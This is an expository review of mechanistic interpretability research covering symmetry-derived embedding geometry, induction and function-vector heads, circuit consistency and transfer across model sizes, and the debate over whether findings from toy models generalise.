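One of their tests uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Moving two chords up by the same interval should leave M unchanged, and so should a mirror operation that swaps major and minor. Averaging over these changes reduces M from 300 separate values to 19, which still explain 82% of its variance. The theory then predicts that the embeddings form circles, the strongest with frequency 5. On that circle, a semitone is 5/12 of a turn, so a musical fifth (seven semitones) is 35/12 turns, or 1/12 short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours, as on the circle of fifths. The predicted positions match the embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

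For stars, M should depend only on the angle between two stars in the sky, and the predicted shapes are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere. Storan and colleagues found these in the activations of five of the seven language models they examined, including Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters. They also found a weaker version in the word statistics of four stargazing guides, but no sign of the symmetry in 17 million tokens of Wikipedia, where the same words usually refer to other things. So whether a symmetry exists can depend on the kind of text. Their theorems cover only word embeddings, so the match with language models is an empirical finding.

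Dates, places and character counts also have approximate symmetries, but a symmetry in text does not determine how a model computes. Storan and colleagues distinguish models trained on a group operation, such as modular addition, from models trained on text whose statistics happen to be symmetric. The symmetry in modular addition is part of the task, so it constrains both the representation and the answer, whereas a symmetry in text may constrain only the representation. For example, Llama represents the months as a circle but adds them in base 10. Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, does use a curve to compute where to break a line.

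Many other parts of language have no useful symmetry. If we replace France with Japan in a question about capitals, the answer changes from Paris to Tokyo, but we can only work out the new answer by looking it up in a list of capitals. Even if all countries were interchangeable in text, M would have one value for a country paired with itself and another for any two different countries, so no small set of waves would describe it better than any other set of directions. A separate feature for each country, as in a sparse dictionary, would work just as well.

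Grammar has some small symmetries. If swapping singular and plural left the statistics unchanged, the only possible wave would be +1 for one and −1 for the other. This is an ordinary direction, so calling it a Fourier feature adds nothing. Karkada and colleagues say that the geometry of hierarchical attributes remains unexplained. Intentions, such as whether a request is harmful, have no obvious order or spacing that a shift could preserve. Dictionary descriptions don't need a symmetry, so they are the more natural candidates here, although they have other weaknesses.

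### Induction heads

The best case of a small-model circuit that researchers have found again in large models involves neither numbers nor waves. Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in two-layer transformers without MLPs. These attention heads continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, they promote "sat". The mechanism has two steps:

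1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position. The position of "sat" then also holds the information that "cat" came before it.
2. At the second "cat", the induction head looks for a position whose preceding token was "cat". It finds "sat" and copies it to the output.

The same two steps work for any pair of tokens, so this is an algorithm rather than a table of common phrases. In the small networks, researchers could read the mechanism directly from the weights.

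Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then asked how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. Across 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters, every model with more than one layer abruptly got better at in-context learning early in training, just as its induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture of small models so that induction heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too.

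They rated their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues rely partly on extrapolation to extend the second claim to large models. Their measurements all look alike in small and large models, and they would expect to see some sign if the mechanism changed with size. But they note that larger models have more heads and could form other multi-step circuits at the same time as induction heads, and that these circuits might contribute more to in-context learning.

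Later evidence supports this alternative, at least for learning from examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. In "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", the task is to name opposites. Simple copying cannot produce "slow", because neither "fast" nor "slow" appears earlier in the prompt.

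To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples and replaced one head's output with its average from unshuffled prompts. A head scored highly if this made the correct answer more likely. They removed induction heads and function-vector heads separately from 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. In the smallest model, both kinds mattered about equally. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt performance no more than removing random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads were kept.

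Part of the disagreement comes from how the two studies measure in-context learning. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads still mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads were induction heads earlier in training. So induction heads carry over to larger models, but how much they contribute in a small model is a misleading guide to how much they contribute in a larger one.

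How much induction heads contribute also depends on the task and the architecture. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences. Without induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that models that gain layers during training, or run the same layers repeatedly, rely more on induction heads than ordinary transformers.

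*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) gives a simple equation that uses batch size and context length to predict when induction heads will form during training, whatever the size of the model. Repeated pairs of words in the training data also strongly affect whether the heads form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the weights of a simplified two-layer transformer stay within a 19-dimensional subspace during training. Three of these dimensions account for the formation of an induction head.

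### Why induction heads carried over better than modular addition

The small models in which researchers found induction heads were language models, trained like large ones to predict the next token, and text is full of repeated names and phrases. By contrast, explicit modular addition is rare in text, so a special circuit for it would do little to improve a language model's predictions.

Induction heads are also easier to look for in a new model. Researchers show the model a random sequence of tokens twice and measure how much attention each head gives to the token that followed the current one the first time. This test requires no knowledge of the model's weights or features. There is no equally simple test for a Clock algorithm, because the Pizza algorithm and a table of digit sums can produce similar waves.

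But the simple test shows only what a head does, not how. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2. An earlier head finds the previous "cat" and copies its position in the text, and the induction head rotates that position forward by one token. This mechanism is close to a Fourier description because it uses the symmetry of positions. So two models can both have induction heads but use different algorithms, much like Clock and Pizza networks.

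### Circuits across model sizes

A circuit may be more likely to recur when the small and large models come from the same family. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The models had to complete sentences with the right name, pronoun, year or verb form. The abilities and the heads behind them emerged after similar amounts of training at every size. On the name task, the algorithm also stayed similar across sizes and over training, even when different heads carried it out. Larger models did generally have larger circuits. The researchers chose tasks that small models can do, so these results are weak evidence about abilities that only large models have.

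The earlier paper *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examined how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, performs one such ability, naming the letter of the correct answer in a multiple-choice test. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time, while a version with 7 billion parameters scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The smaller version did somewhat better when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead, which suggests that it could identify some correct answers but not match them to their letters. A study of the smaller version could not have found the circuit that the larger one uses to name the letter.

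The methods still worked on the larger model. Out of 5,200 attention heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter. Some heads appeared to respond to an item's place in a list, such as the third label. This explained their behaviour on ordinary questions, but only partly explained it when Lieberum and colleagues replaced A, B, C and D with random letters.

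Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to predict a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's. They first scored the importance of each attention head and MLP in the smaller model. Writing these scores as a vector s, they learned a matrix W and computed

m = σ(sW)

where σ squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1. Each component of the larger model then received m times its normal activation plus (1−m) times its activation on a corrupted prompt. Training adjusted W so that the larger model kept its normal predictions with as few components as possible.

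The table shows results for multiple-choice questions. The scores measure how much of the model's behaviour a circuit preserves, averaged over circuit sizes. They can exceed 1 because a circuit can outperform the whole model. The last column is calculated after subtracting the score of an untrained W, which was 0.28 in the last row and 0.25 in the others.

| Model pair | Predicted circuit | Circuit found directly | Share of the improvement recovered |
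|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

Shao and colleagues conclude that prediction works best from the 1B to the 3B Llama-3 model and gets harder as the gap in model size grows. But on this task, the predicted circuits for the 3B and 8B models score about the same. The first row looks so good mainly because the direct method did badly on the 3B model.

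The small model's scores contain useful information, since shuffling them generally made the predictions much worse. But the predictions also depend on the larger model, which has to be run to train W. For the first pair, W has 528 × 700 = 369,600 entries. Matching components at similar relative depths did no better than an untrained W.

### What would it mean to find the same circuit?

These comparisons assume that a model has one circuit for each task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) challenge this assumption in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched GPT-2 for small sets of connections that could do the name task with all others switched off, and penalised any overlap with sets they had already found. Two sets, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both got every answer right but shared only 96 connections. Chen and colleagues found 20 good sets in total. They also found a set with just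 three connections, but none of the three was essential, because there were good sets without each one.

Two valid circuits in one model may hardly overlap, which weakens the case for comparing models by the overlap between their circuits. It is less clear that GPT-2 normally uses all these circuits, because a subnetwork that can do a task alone may not do it when the rest of the network is running. Switching off only the first set's connections reduced accuracy to 46%, although 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections were still on. The second set was therefore not a working backup under those conditions.

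Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which circuits in different models can correspond:

- Functional: their components do the same job.
- Developmental: they form at similar points in training.
- Positional: they are in similar layers.
- Relational: their components connect to other components in similar ways.
- Configurational: they have a similar geometry, for example in the space of weights or activations.

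Trott tested two of these, developmental and positional correspondence, on heads that attend to the previous token, which are needed for the first step of induction. In nine training runs of each of four Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, such heads appeared after about 2 billion tokens. Developmental correspondence was strong, since the amount of training alone explained 95% of the variance in how strongly the best head attended to the previous token. The layer varied much more, even between runs of the same model. This weak positional correspondence fits the failure of depth matching in Shao and colleagues' experiment. But Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions.

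Trott thinks functional correspondence is probably the only kind that two circuits must have to count as the same, and that the other kinds add confidence. Whether two circuits count as the same then depends on how precisely researchers define the function, as it does for the Clock and Pizza algorithms. Similar geometry would not be enough to show that two circuits are the same, since both of these algorithms use circles.

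Automated tools might reduce the need to generalise between models by quickly finding the circuits in each new one. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory of how and why those circuits differ.

### The dispute over small networks

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argues that toy tasks are an easier kind of problem, not just a smaller one. To explain a network, someone has to think of a program that matches what it does. People can do this for modular addition because they can write such a program themselves. Casper compares relying on toy tasks to treating the study of simple hand-written algorithms as progress towards software that writes programs automatically. He also argues that work on toy tasks should eventually lead to competitive engineering tools, but he saw no clear trend in that direction after six years of circuits research.

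Defenders see small networks as model organisms, like the peas in which Mendel discovered rules of inheritance. They accept that a result about a small network is only about that network, but they value such results because researchers can check an explanation fully and learn which methods to trust. This answers part of Casper's objection, because a small network does not have to resemble a language model to expose a bad method. For example, Wu and colleagues found in small networks trained on group operations that causal interventions can appear to support a wrong explanation, and this warning applies to networks of any size.

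It is harder to show that these descriptions lead to useful tools. Fourier analysis helped researchers find out how Llama adds, which is a success for work that began with small networks, but it has not yet produced a competitive engineering tool. Dictionary features did worse than a linear probe in Google DeepMind's practical test.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, object to the whole approach. They see large models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak interactions produce behaviour that the separate parts do not have. They compare this to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. An explanation that a person can grasp would have to compress terabytes of weights into about a paragraph, and if that were possible, they argue, the model could probably be far smaller. They add that compression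 loses the unusual cases in which safety problems often arise. They would rather start from patterns of activity across many neurons and use these to monitor and change a model's behaviour.

The argument about compression is strongest against attempts to explain a whole model. An explanation of one behaviour can be much shorter, such as the account of the 28 neurons that help Llama add. Not all research in this area starts from individual parts, either. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to work at the level with the most invariances. The symmetry argument does this, because it predicts the shape of a representation from the statistics of text without tracing individual neurons. Karkada and colleagues propose combining this kind of theory with work on how the parts of a model fit together.

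The objection about unusual cases is harder to answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the Chinchilla study, in which a small change to the answer labels exposed a gap in the explanation. Nobody can check a language model on every input, so a description may fail on inputs that researchers did not think to test.

Neel Nanda, who worked out the modular addition circuit, expects trained models to contain structure that people can understand, because the models learn algorithms that suit their architecture. But he considers it a crucial mistake to build elegant theories on toy models and never check them on real language models, which are much messier. The experiments on months in Llama are one such check.
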